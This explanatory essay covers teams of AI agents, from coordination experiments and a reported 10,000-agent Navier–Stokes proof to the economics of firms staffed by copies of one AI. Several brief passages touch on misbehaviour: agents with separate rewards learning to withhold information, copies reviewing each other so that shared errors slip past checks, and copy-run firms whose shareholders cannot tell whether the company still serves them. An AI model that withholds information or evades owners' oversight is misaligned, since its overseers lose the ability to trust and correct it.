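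*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (Burtenshaw and Rasul, 2026), written for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes training a team of four copies of a very small model to share information. Each copy receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in the right order. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the experiment, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 rounds of training, while the team's output fell from about 13,000 tokens per attempt to 8,000. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not trained on. An untrained team solved only 37.5% of them, even with eight tries at each.

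The experiment did not compare the team with a single agent that had all the numbers. That agent would only have to sort them, because the task is difficult mainly when the numbers are divided among several agents. The training therefore reduced a coordination problem that a single agent would not have had.

The task comes from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, who reached 93% with four agents and explain why larger teams find it harder. Suppose that each number reaches the agent collecting them with probability *q*, independently of the rest. In a team of *N* agents, the collector has all the numbers with probability

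$$q^{N-1}$$

If *q* is 0.95, this chance is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen. The odds improve because any agent may act as the collector, but they still fall as the team grows unless communication becomes more reliable. The agents had trained in teams of four and struggled in teams of sixteen.

Jha and colleagues also changed the agents' rewards. When each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, teams of four succeeded just 13% of the time. Sending a number helped only the others, so the agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many eventually sent nothing. The agents were copies of one model, but separate rewards had given them conflicting aims.

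*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single model on questions that required facts from an average of 11 financial reports or academic papers. The single model received every document and scored 68.0 out of 100. The team, which had one agent per document and a coordinator to combine their findings, scored 58.1 but cost 38% as much. Its document agents used a cheaper model, which could explain part of the gap. A single agent that searched the collection and saw only extracts scored 32.8, so the advantage of one mind seems to depend on taking in everything at once, which no current model can do with a large enough library.

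Teams have also beaten single agents given the same computing power. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that learn from practice how to divide up roles and discussion. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the teams averaged 66.7%. Their strongest member, working alone, scored 48.8%, or 58.7% when given as much computing power as the team. Teamwork helped most where the agents could recognise correct reasoning after one of them had produced it.

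### When copies make the same mistake

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so their errors may well be correlated.

Jha and colleagues saw this in a second task, a maze in which every junction has three doors. Each agent explored its own copy of the maze, and all saw the doors listed in the same order. Teams that could not communicate did worse when the exit was behind the second door on the list, and much worse when it was behind the third, because agents with similar habits tended to start down the same branch. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was. Six of them succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six agents that had trained and searched separately.

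An example shows how much a shared habit can cost. If four agents each have a 50% chance of finding the exit, independently, at least one of them succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^4 \approx 94\%$$

Now suppose that each agent succeeds 90% of the time in half the mazes, which suit the agents' habits, and only 10% of the time in the rest. Each agent still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds falls to about 67%, because it is only 34% in the mazes that don't suit them.

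Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that team members' successes also overlapped a good deal on harder problems, perhaps because some problems are harder for everyone. A perfect selector, which chose the right answer whenever any member had found it, would have scored 59.0%, only ten points more than the strongest member alone. If the other members had together solved just 30% of the problems, and their successes had been independent of the strongest member's, the selector would have scored 64%.

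Better organisation can reduce the problem without changing the model. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, found that AI systems tend to settle into one line of reasoning, an "idea basin", and stay there. On 23 very hard mathematics problems, independent agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A system that deliberately explored alternatives, and had a team check each promising answer, solved 18 (78%). These differences are based on a small number of problems.

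Another remedy, combining different models in a team, brought Kim and colleagues little benefit. In a small web-browsing test of 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained two points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model. Mixing models often meant adding weaker ones, so the test doesn't show what would happen with models that were equally good but had different weaknesses. It is hard to separate the effect of diversity from that of ability, as in the dispute over Hong and Page's simulation.

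Correlated errors make it risky to have copies of a model check each other's work. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a second copy reviews them all. If the reviewer misses one mistake in five, 4% of all the answers will be wrong and still pass. But if whatever misled the first copy also misleads the reviewer 70% of the time, 14% will be wrong and still pass, and the copies' agreement will make those answers look more reliable than they are.

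A lone agent that reviews its own work has the same weakness, so correlated errors are not an argument for a single mind. But they do reduce one of the main advantages of a group. The teams in Shaw's 1932 experiment did well partly because their members spotted each other's faults. Copies can recover some of that advantage when they have a test that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked together to write the smallest possible program that could still recognise handwritten digits. They could measure its size and accuracy, so they knew which of their teammates' ideas were worth copying. Their program took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best from four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Park and colleagues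 warn that separate agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress.

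## Ten thousand AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, roughly a thousand times as many agents as the largest teams that Kim and colleagues tested. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

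The agents proved that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, an older OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using, and that OpenAI denied their work had influenced its proof.

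### How OpenAI organised the work

On 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents in the same group could message each other.

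The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Versions A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D say that a flow can break down. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups, with separate groups for each side, so the agents never had to agree on which answer was more likely. A single mind would also have to divide its effort between the two answers.

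OpenAI also tried some problems it considered easier, including the Euler version of the question, which asks whether a fluid without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) can develop a singularity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and showed that it can, even with no outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution to start from. The Euler work had taken about 50 of the 88 hours, so these extra agents spent at most about 38 hours on Navier–Stokes.

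OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts for other groups. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. During the run, OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of the model that was still in training.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each sent an average of 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message it sent. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. Even if every message had passed between a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have exchanged one, unless agents could write to many others at once. Like the Linux developers, most of them must have worked without talking to each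 other directly.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at "millions of dollars". OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The new model may cost more or less to run, and both estimates cover only what the agents wrote. Reading was the main extra expense in the teams Vals AI tested, and OpenAI did not say how much its agents read.

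OpenAI's announcement also left out most of what an organisational researcher would want to know. OpenAI did not say how many groups there were, whether the winning group had leaders, or how its members divided the proof and decided to abandon an idea. It also did not say how many of the 10,000 agents contributed to the final argument, or whether a smaller team of agents using the same model had tried the problem and failed.

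### One mind or a collective

All the agents ran on one model, so in one sense a single mind was working in 10,000 places. The agents all had the same skills and, unlike Brooks's programmers, didn't have to train newcomers. They resembled Yudkowsky's telepathic Einsteins, except that the agents had to send each other messages.

In other respects the agents were a collective. Those in different groups knew different things and learned about each other's progress through summaries. People at OpenAI, outside the team, made some of the most important decisions. They chose the problems, split up the versions and moved agents to Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents were therefore a bit like the couriers with a dispatcher, although this dispatcher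 left them to find their own routes.

Either way, the run is good evidence that a team of 10,000 agents can do extremely difficult work despite the problems of coordinating them. But it doesn't show how much the team's size helped, because OpenAI's new model was also "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra and improved during the run. Perhaps a hundred copies would have been enough, as they were for the Euler problem, or perhaps 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra would also have succeeded. The run is also weak evidence of how often such teams succeed, because OpenAI started on several problems and moved its agents to the most promising one.

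Mathematics also suits large teams of copies unusually well, because Lean can check their proofs. It would reject a faulty proof even if all 10,000 copies had approved it, whereas a company choosing a strategy has no such test.

A much smaller human team soon proved a stronger result than OpenAI's. In September, Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, had shown that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity under an outside force. The Next Web notes that they posted their work with Lean versions that anyone could check. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that on 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can develop a singularity without an outside force. This result is stronger because the official versions C and D allow any suitable force,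 including zero. It also means that some of OpenAI's groups had been trying to prove something false.

The contrast suggests that people can get a result of this kind without managing 10,000 agents as OpenAI did. It is weaker evidence about whether using many agents helps, because two people relying heavily on AI may still use a lot of computing power. Buckmaster and Alpöge also had ten more weeks, during which they could read OpenAI's published proof.

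### Speed or harder problems

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that people expect too much of large agent teams. He separates speed from what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. More agents can get through many problems faster, but he says the gains from adding agents on harder problems often "diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". If so, even a billion copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

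Naam compares curves of the gains measured in experiments with teams of agents with curves of the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. He draws the curves for up to 100 agents, then extends them to a billion. To put them on one scale, he counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit.

The gap between the curves depends heavily on how far they are extended beyond the data. Suppose both gain one unit as the number of agents rises from 1 to 10. The first then gains another unit with every further tenfold increase, while the second grows as the square root of the number of agents. At 100 agents, the first has gained 2 units and the second about 4, a difference that a few noisy experiments could easily miss. At a billion agents, the gains are 9 units and about 14,600. Nobody has run a billion agents,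 so this enormous gap comes from assuming that each formula continues to hold. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion.

He also cites evidence from AI research itself. OpenAI increased its use of tokens per researcher 124 times, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the relationship followed a power law, doubling the tokens would produce about 7% more experiments. This figure doesn't measure team size, however, and researchers may have run short of computer chips or used the extra tokens to design better experiments. The figure fits the wider argument Naam made a few weeks earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that AI's ability to speed up its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

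Several of the replies concern that wider case. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sets Naam's posts against an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who cites the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has become good at, because both reward persistence and connecting distant ideas, and both produce results that a machine can check. Smith also cites a guess by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was responsible for around 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Both arguments could be right without contradicting Naam about team size, since better models could produce these gains without larger teams. Noah Smith, who published Naam's posts on his blog, similarly said he wasn't sure how much the limits of agent teams mattered while the models were improving so quickly.

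The philosopher Toby Ord addressed team size more directly. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises Ord's analysis, which treats extra agents as another way of buying more thinking. If each of *N* agents writes *T* tokens, the team performs about as well as one agent that writes

$$T \times N^{\lambda}$$

tokens. Economists call *λ* the "stepping on toes" parameter. If it were 1, the agents would never get in each other's way, and if it were 0, extra agents would add nothing. Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each therefore wrote half as much, and the team could in theory finish in half the time. This corresponds to a *λ* of 0.5. More generally, he estimates that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens from one agent.

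If this pattern held up to 10,000 agents, which is four tenfold increases, the team would match a lone agent that did between 81 and 625 times as much thinking as each member. If all the agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the lone agent would have needed between ten months and just over six years. The lone agent would have been much cheaper, though, because the team would have written between 16 and 123 times as many tokens.

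Ord therefore agrees with Naam that the main benefit is speed, but its size worries him. He had hoped for a lower *λ*, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. His calculation also shows why speed and difficulty are hard to separate. If a problem would take one agent six years, a team that solves it in four days has in practice solved a problem that the lone agent could not.

A lone agent might not manage it even in six years. On the same assumptions, it would have to write one to eight billion tokens. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of one million tokens, after which a model has to compress its earlier work and probably makes poorer use of further thinking. He suspects that teams may become competitive beyond that point. But context windows also limit teams, because ten agents that each fill most of a window with their own thoughts can't read each other's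 work in full.

How much agents get in each other's way may also change. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that the returns could grow as developers learn to coordinate agents better. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* allows for this by setting a limit on how well researchers can work in parallel that new technology can raise. Organisation already seems to matter. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a system that more than a thousand agents could use together, and reports that irregular networks of agents did better than regular ones.

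### A simulation of tasks with dependent steps

*Predictable Swarm Scaling*, by the AI researcher Wenhao Chai (2026), uses a simulation to study how much an agent team can gain when steps depend on each other. Each task is a network of steps, and an agent can start a step only after the team has finished all the steps it builds on. The simulation imitates a search for a good recipe for training an AI model. Every step is a variation on an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several.

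A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Early steps are quick, and about five in six variations improve on the recipe they came from. In the deepest layer, a step takes ten times as long and only about one in three is an improvement. Chai chose several of these settings to match two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator, so the simulation may not describe other kinds of work.

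Chai compares one agent with what he calls a standard swarm, in which a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever another agent runs out of steps it can do. He scores the result by coverage, which is the share of steps the team has finished, and by best score, which is the value of the best recipe it has found. Chai concludes that, under suitable conditions, a simulation like this can roughly predict the best structure for a team and how the team's results will grow with its size.

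The settings alone imply that one agent would need about 3,000 units of time to finish a typical task, where one unit is the time the first step takes. Any path to the deepest layer passes through all 17 layers and takes about 94 units, so no team can finish more than about 32 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit.

The best structure depends on what is being scored. Sharing one network of steps gives higher coverage, because separate teams would repeat each other's work. Once a team has explored most of its network, though, extra agents can't improve its best recipe, while an independent attempt may start in a more promising direction. Chai gives a typical network's best recipe a score of about 0.83. Only about 17% of networks contain a recipe that scores 0.95 or more, but four complete, independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of finding one. Sharing therefore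 suits a small team or a short deadline, and separate groups are better when there are more agents than one network can use. OpenAI combined the two by running separate groups and later passing ideas between them.

A simpler version of the model shows how speed and difficulty trade off. Suppose every attempt changes the current best recipe by a random amount with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, as in Chai's deepest layer. In each round, every agent makes one attempt, then all continue from the best recipe so far. Sharing that recipe takes no time or effort.

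| Agents | Average gain from 100 attempts in total | Rounds that takes | Average gain in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1 | 20.1 |

If the total number of attempts is fixed at 100, one agent gains nearly ten times as much as a hundred agents, because each of its attempts can build on every earlier success. If the agents instead have a deadline of ten rounds, a hundred gain ten times as much as one. Naam's claim is about right when attempts are limited but misleading when time is limited. Adding agents still brings diminishing returns under the deadline, and 10,000 would gain only about 33.

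### Varying the number of agents

To separate the effect of numbers from the effect of ability, researchers would have to give the same model the same total computing budget and change only the number of agents. They could try one agent, then ten, a hundred and so on, making several attempts at each size on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Kim and colleagues did something similar, but with much smaller teams and easier tasks.

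If the lone agent solved as many problems as the large teams but took longer, the teams' advantage would be speed. If the large teams solved problems that the lone agent never did, their separate lines of thought or their larger combined memory must have helped. Researchers could also run a team of the same size whose members can't communicate. If that team did equally well, the benefit would come from having many chances to be lucky, not from cooperation.

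Repeating a run as large as the Navier–Stokes one with a single agent would be impractical. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which would take one agent about 100 years at the same pace. A test the size of the Euler run is more realistic. The hundred agents in that run worked about 5,000 hours in total, which would take ten agents three weeks and one agent seven months. The researchers would need an unsolved problem, because otherwise the agents might look up the answer.

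## A company staffed by copies of one AI

Suppose all of a company's workers and managers were copies of one AI, and they all wanted what its owner wants. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were a bit like this, but a company also has to decide what to make, what to charge and which risks to take, and it has no equivalent of Lean to check its decisions. If human companies stop growing because people's aims conflict, a company of copies should be able to grow far larger.

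### Why human companies stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when markets can coordinate production through prices. He argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, and they may not know months ahead what they will need. An employer can instead make one contract with a worker and then decide from day to day, within limits, what the worker should do.

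Companies save these costs, but Coase thought a company would expand only until organising one more transaction cost it as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another company. He expected the cost of organising to rise with size, partly because managers would make more mistakes about where to use resources. It would rise faster if the company's work was spread over a wide area, if its activities were very different from each other, or if prices were likely to change. All three would be difficulties even if its staff were perfectly loyal. Coase also noted that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising a company. AI could therefore make companies smaller if it reduced the cost of negotiating contracts more than the cost of management.

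Oliver Williamson, another economist, put the limit into mathematical form in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). His model is about control loss, the share of a leader's intention that disappears as orders and reports pass through layers of management. If a fraction *α* of the intention survives each step, the fraction that survives *k* steps is

$$\alpha^k$$

If 90% survives each of six steps, 53% reaches the bottom. If 99% survives each step, 94% does.

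Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat, though nobody had any reason to prefer a cat. Williamson therefore said that control loss would occur even if everyone in a company had the same objectives, and that conflicting objectives would make it worse.

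A simplified version of his model shows how control loss can limit a company's size. Suppose each manager supervises ten people. A worker who carried out the leader's intentions perfectly would bring in £200 a day, and each worker costs £100 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. A company with *k* steps between its leader and its workers then makes a daily profit of

$$10^k\,(200\,\alpha^k - 100)$$

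If *α* is 0.9, the company does best with six steps and a million workers, making about £6.3 million a day. With a seventh step and ten million workers, it would lose about £43 million a day. If *α* is 0.99, the best number of steps is 68, and the company would need more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. A modest improvement at each step therefore removes the limit in practice, as long as *α* doesn't fall as the company grows. This favours a company of copies, but clearer messages could produce the improvement just as well as greater loyalty could.

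A company might try to avoid control loss by leaving its divisions alone and stepping in only when that would help. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why human companies struggle to do this, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). If a boss can step in, employees have a reason to lobby for decisions that suit them. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. Employees spend time polishing their credentials, and they distort what they report, which leads bosses to make worse decisions. Companies also adopt rules to discourage lobbying, but these can do harm too. Promotion by seniority, for example, gives employees less to lobby for but can put the wrong person in charge. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, likewise finds that closed-door policies and rigid rules can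 be a company's best defence against lobbying. Some red tape therefore exists because employees have their own aims, and a company of copies could do without it.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate this with Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying large production bonuses to its key people. A Tenneco executive said that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone", and within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its explorationists. Employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied the bonuses, which copies of an AI presumably wouldn't. But Tenneco's executives may also have wrongly believed that they could cut Houston's pay without losing its staff, a mistake that even a perfectly loyal manager can make.

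### Are large companies less efficient?

If coordination gets harder as companies grow, we might expect large companies to make less profit per employee. The physicist Geoffrey West reported this pattern in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* (West, 2011). In his preliminary data on American public companies, sales rose in proportion to the number of employees, but profits rose more slowly. West suggested that bureaucracy was crowding out innovation, and said that companies, like animals, grow quickly and then stop. The blog post *Cities are superlinear, companies are not* quotes the writer Stewart Brand's summary of West's research, which mentions a "4/5 ratio". If this means that profit grows as the number of employees to the power 0.8, a company with ten times as many employees makes 6.3 times the profit, or 37% less per employee.

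A later study that West co-wrote suggests the opposite. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) used data on 31,553 American companies from 1950 to 2018 and measured company size by assets. On average, a company with ten times the assets made about 7.1 times the profit with only 5.5 times the employees. This implies about 29% more profit per employee, although profit per dollar of assets was 29% lower. The analysis covered only profitable companies. It also found no sign of a maximum company size, contrary to what West had said in 2011.

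These results depend on how size is measured. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Company scaling and its deviations*, measured size by sales and found that every other financial indicator grew more slowly. These indicators included liabilities, which should grow faster than sales according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. Random variation may explain part of the disagreement. A company with exceptionally high sales is often having a good year, and its other figures tend to be less exceptional, so they seem to lag behind sales. The same happens with any other imperfect measure of size, including the number of employees, which West used.

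By most estimates, large companies produce more per worker than small ones. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, cites an estimate by the consultants McKinsey that American firms with fewer than 500 employees are 47% as productive as larger ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes such gaps partly to economies of scale and to large firms' readiness to adopt new technology. Berlingieri, Calligaris and Criscuolo (2018) found that the link between size and productivity is much weaker in services than in manufacturing. But productive firms are also more likely to become large, so the link doesn't prove that size makes them productive.

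These data give little support to the idea that bureaucracy severely hampers large companies. They don't refute Coase or Williamson, though, because a company can be very efficient on average and still have good reason not to take on one more activity.

### Dai's argument

Wei Dai applied this economics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019). He argued that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of workers. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would avoid the costs "caused by value differences", which he thought made up almost all coordination costs. For instance, it would not need to audit its staff, and they would not need to show off to win promotion. Bostrom had made much the same point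 about an AI's loyal modules. Dai went further, saying he saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

Conflicting aims also waste effort between companies. Milgrom and Roberts describe how De Beers sold diamonds in 1980, when it supplied 80 to 85% of the world market. Every five weeks it offered each buyer a box of stones at a fixed price, and it stopped inviting buyers who refused. In an ordinary market, buyers would have studied every stone to get a better deal, and De Beers would have had to study them as closely to protect itself. Most of this work would only have affected who got the money. If copies of one AI ran both businesses for the same owner, neither side would need to study the stones to bargain over them, though someone would still have to examine each stone before cutting it.

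Dai also mentions the gains from merging monopolies. Suppose one monopoly makes toy motors for £20 each, and another puts them into toy cars at no further cost. At a price of £*P*, customers buy 100 − *P* cars a day. The motor company does best by charging £60 for a motor, and the car company then does best by charging £80 for a car. They sell 20 cars a day and make £1,200 between them. If they merge, the car division can get its motors at cost, and the merged company does best by charging £60 for a car. It then sells 40 cars a day and makes £1,600. Human companies can merge for the same reason, but Dai thinks that their growing coordination costs eventually cancel out gains like this.

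Dai expected some countries to put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete the rest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that democracies already have institutions to prevent companies from gaining too much power, and that countries don't vanish just because they are less efficient. Dai agreed that political pressure against concentrated power might last, but thought that countries which gave in to it could fall far behind. He recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this "a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future".

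### Copying workers and pooling what they learn

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses companies staffed by copies of emulations, programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. A company could save an emulation in its most alert state, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The company could also train thousands of copies in different ways and use the most successful as the template for the next generation.

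Most people would object to their own deletion. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI takeoff, describes a similar economy in more detail. He expects most workers to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Many would be "spurs", copies made for a short task, after which they end or retire.

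Dai thinks AI companies could grow larger than companies of emulations. The person who makes the best accountant is unlikely to make the best engineer, so a company of emulations has to choose between copying one person for every job, which gives all its workers the same values, and copying the best person for each job. Copies of an AGI could learn different jobs and probably keep the same values.

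*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes a company that is closer to a single mind. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could review every piece of code and answer every customer. The copies would report to a central "mega-Sundar", which would learn from everything they saw. They would communicate by exchanging their internal representations, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Google could spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar alone, because one good strategic decision can be worth billions. A successful AI company could also copy itself, which human companies can't do because their culture depends on particular people.

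Patel says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies will work, and he doesn't think one company would inevitably take over the economy. A company's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside check. He also thinks one agency problem would get worse, because the copies would know everything about the business while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Even if the copies never deceived each other, the shareholders would struggle to tell whether the company was still working for them.

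### What loyal copies still have to do

Loyal copies would be a team with common interests, like the couriers who pooled their earnings. Economists have studied such teams since the 1950s, and Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Each member sees part of the situation and chooses an action, and the result depends on everyone's combined actions. Since the members want the same thing, the only questions left for the theory are what each should find out, whom they should tell and how they should act on what they know.

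Suppose two copies run two bakeries for the same owner, and each knows how busy its own street is. The shops share some customers, so extra loaves in one reduce what the other can charge. Let *q* measure this overlap, from 0 for none to nearly 1 for almost complete. In the simplest version of Marschak and Radner's model, business in the two streets varies independently. If the copies never talk and each responds only to its own street, they gain some amount *G* over ignoring local conditions. If they tell each other everything, they gain

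$$\frac{G}{1-q^2}$$

When *q* is 0.1, talking increases the gain by only 1%. When *q* is 0.5, it increases the gain by 33%, and when *q* is 0.9, it makes the gain more than five times as large. So if messages use any resources, loyal copies whose jobs barely affect each other should mostly work alone. Copies with closely linked jobs have to spend those resources on communication or accept worse decisions, however much they trust each other.

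Processing information also takes time. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) examines how quickly a team can combine many figures into one. Suppose a company needs the total of a million sales figures, and a copy can add two numbers in one step. A subtotal can include at most two of the original figures after one step, four after two steps, and 2*ᵏ* after *k* steps. Nineteen steps can cover only 524,288 figures, so the company needs at least 20. For *N* figures, the minimum number of steps is log₂ *N*, rounded up.

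| Copies adding the figures | Steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 |
| 100 | 10,006 |
| 10,000 | 113 |
| 500,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 |

In the third row, for example, each of 10,000 copies first adds up 100 figures, which takes 99 steps. They then need 14 more steps to combine their subtotals in pairs.

This limit grows very slowly, since a company with a thousand times as many figures would need only ten more steps. If each step took a human manager a day, adding a million figures would take 20 working days, while a machine could add them in a fraction of a second. So the limit is a weak argument against a company of copies that needs only totals. But Radner and Timothy Van Zandt showed in 1992 that such delays can eventually make a larger organisation less efficient, because its decisions rest on older figures. How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change compared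 with how fast the company can process its data.

Reports are harder to combine than numbers, because a useful summary has to leave something out. If a copy merges two reports at a time and keeps 99% of what matters in each round, about 82% remains after 20 rounds. A copy that could merge a hundred reports at a time with the same loss per round would combine the same number of reports in three rounds and keep about 97%. AIs that can read a great deal at once could therefore need far fewer layers of management than people do, which would reduce Williamson's control loss.

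The copies would still need some summaries. Suppose each of 200,000 copies, about as many as Google has employees, writes a daily note of 1,000 tokens. That makes 200 million tokens a day, or 200 times what GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one copy could read all the notes in batches for $200 a day. If every copy read them all, the company would pay $40 million a day, or nearly $15 billion a year. Exchanging internal representations, as Patel imagines, might make each message more accurate or compact, but reading it would still cost money. Patel also suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel might help, because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

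Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont modelled a related trade-off in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), in which the firm's members again share one objective. Members process information faster if they handle the same kind repeatedly, so specialising speeds up their work, but specialists then have to spend time telling each other what they have found.

Copying skills weakens the case for specialising, but each copy still has to read about the customer or project it is working on. Suppose ten customers each send ten questions a day. A copy takes ten minutes to read a customer's file and one minute to answer a question. If each question goes to a fresh copy, the copies spend 1,100 minutes a day on the work. If each customer is assigned its own copy, they spend 200. But when two customers have a dispute with each other, their copies have to share what they know, much as two human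 account managers would.

### Shah's objection

Shah made a less formal version of this point in reply to Dai's post. He found the argument compelling for AGIs that had the right aims, but said that different parts of the company would still have different knowledge and skills. When he had worked in large companies, he wrote, the trouble was that the company's plan, if it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly loyal workers would be better off without the explanation.

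Dai replied that a company of loyal copies could use what Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division would run like a separate company, and a chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when the divisions could gain by coordinating. For example, the chief executive might tell the motor division to supply the car division at cost. The company would then do at least as well as a set of separate companies, so the effort of explaining a large plan would never be a reason to split the company up.

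Staffing a company with loyal copies is a good answer to the problem that Milgrom and Roberts raised. Human companies can't safely promise to step in only when it helps, because their staff will lobby and mislead the boss, which loyal copies wouldn't do. But the chief executive would still have to notice which opportunities were worth taking, and could be wrong, as Tenneco may have been about Houston's bonuses. Shah also worried that divisions inside one company would no longer compete with outsiders. Dai suggested that each division could keep separate accounts, so that the chief executive could close any that lost money. Shah accepted this, but had imagined divisions that became monopolies, which would leave the company with nothing to replace a bad one.

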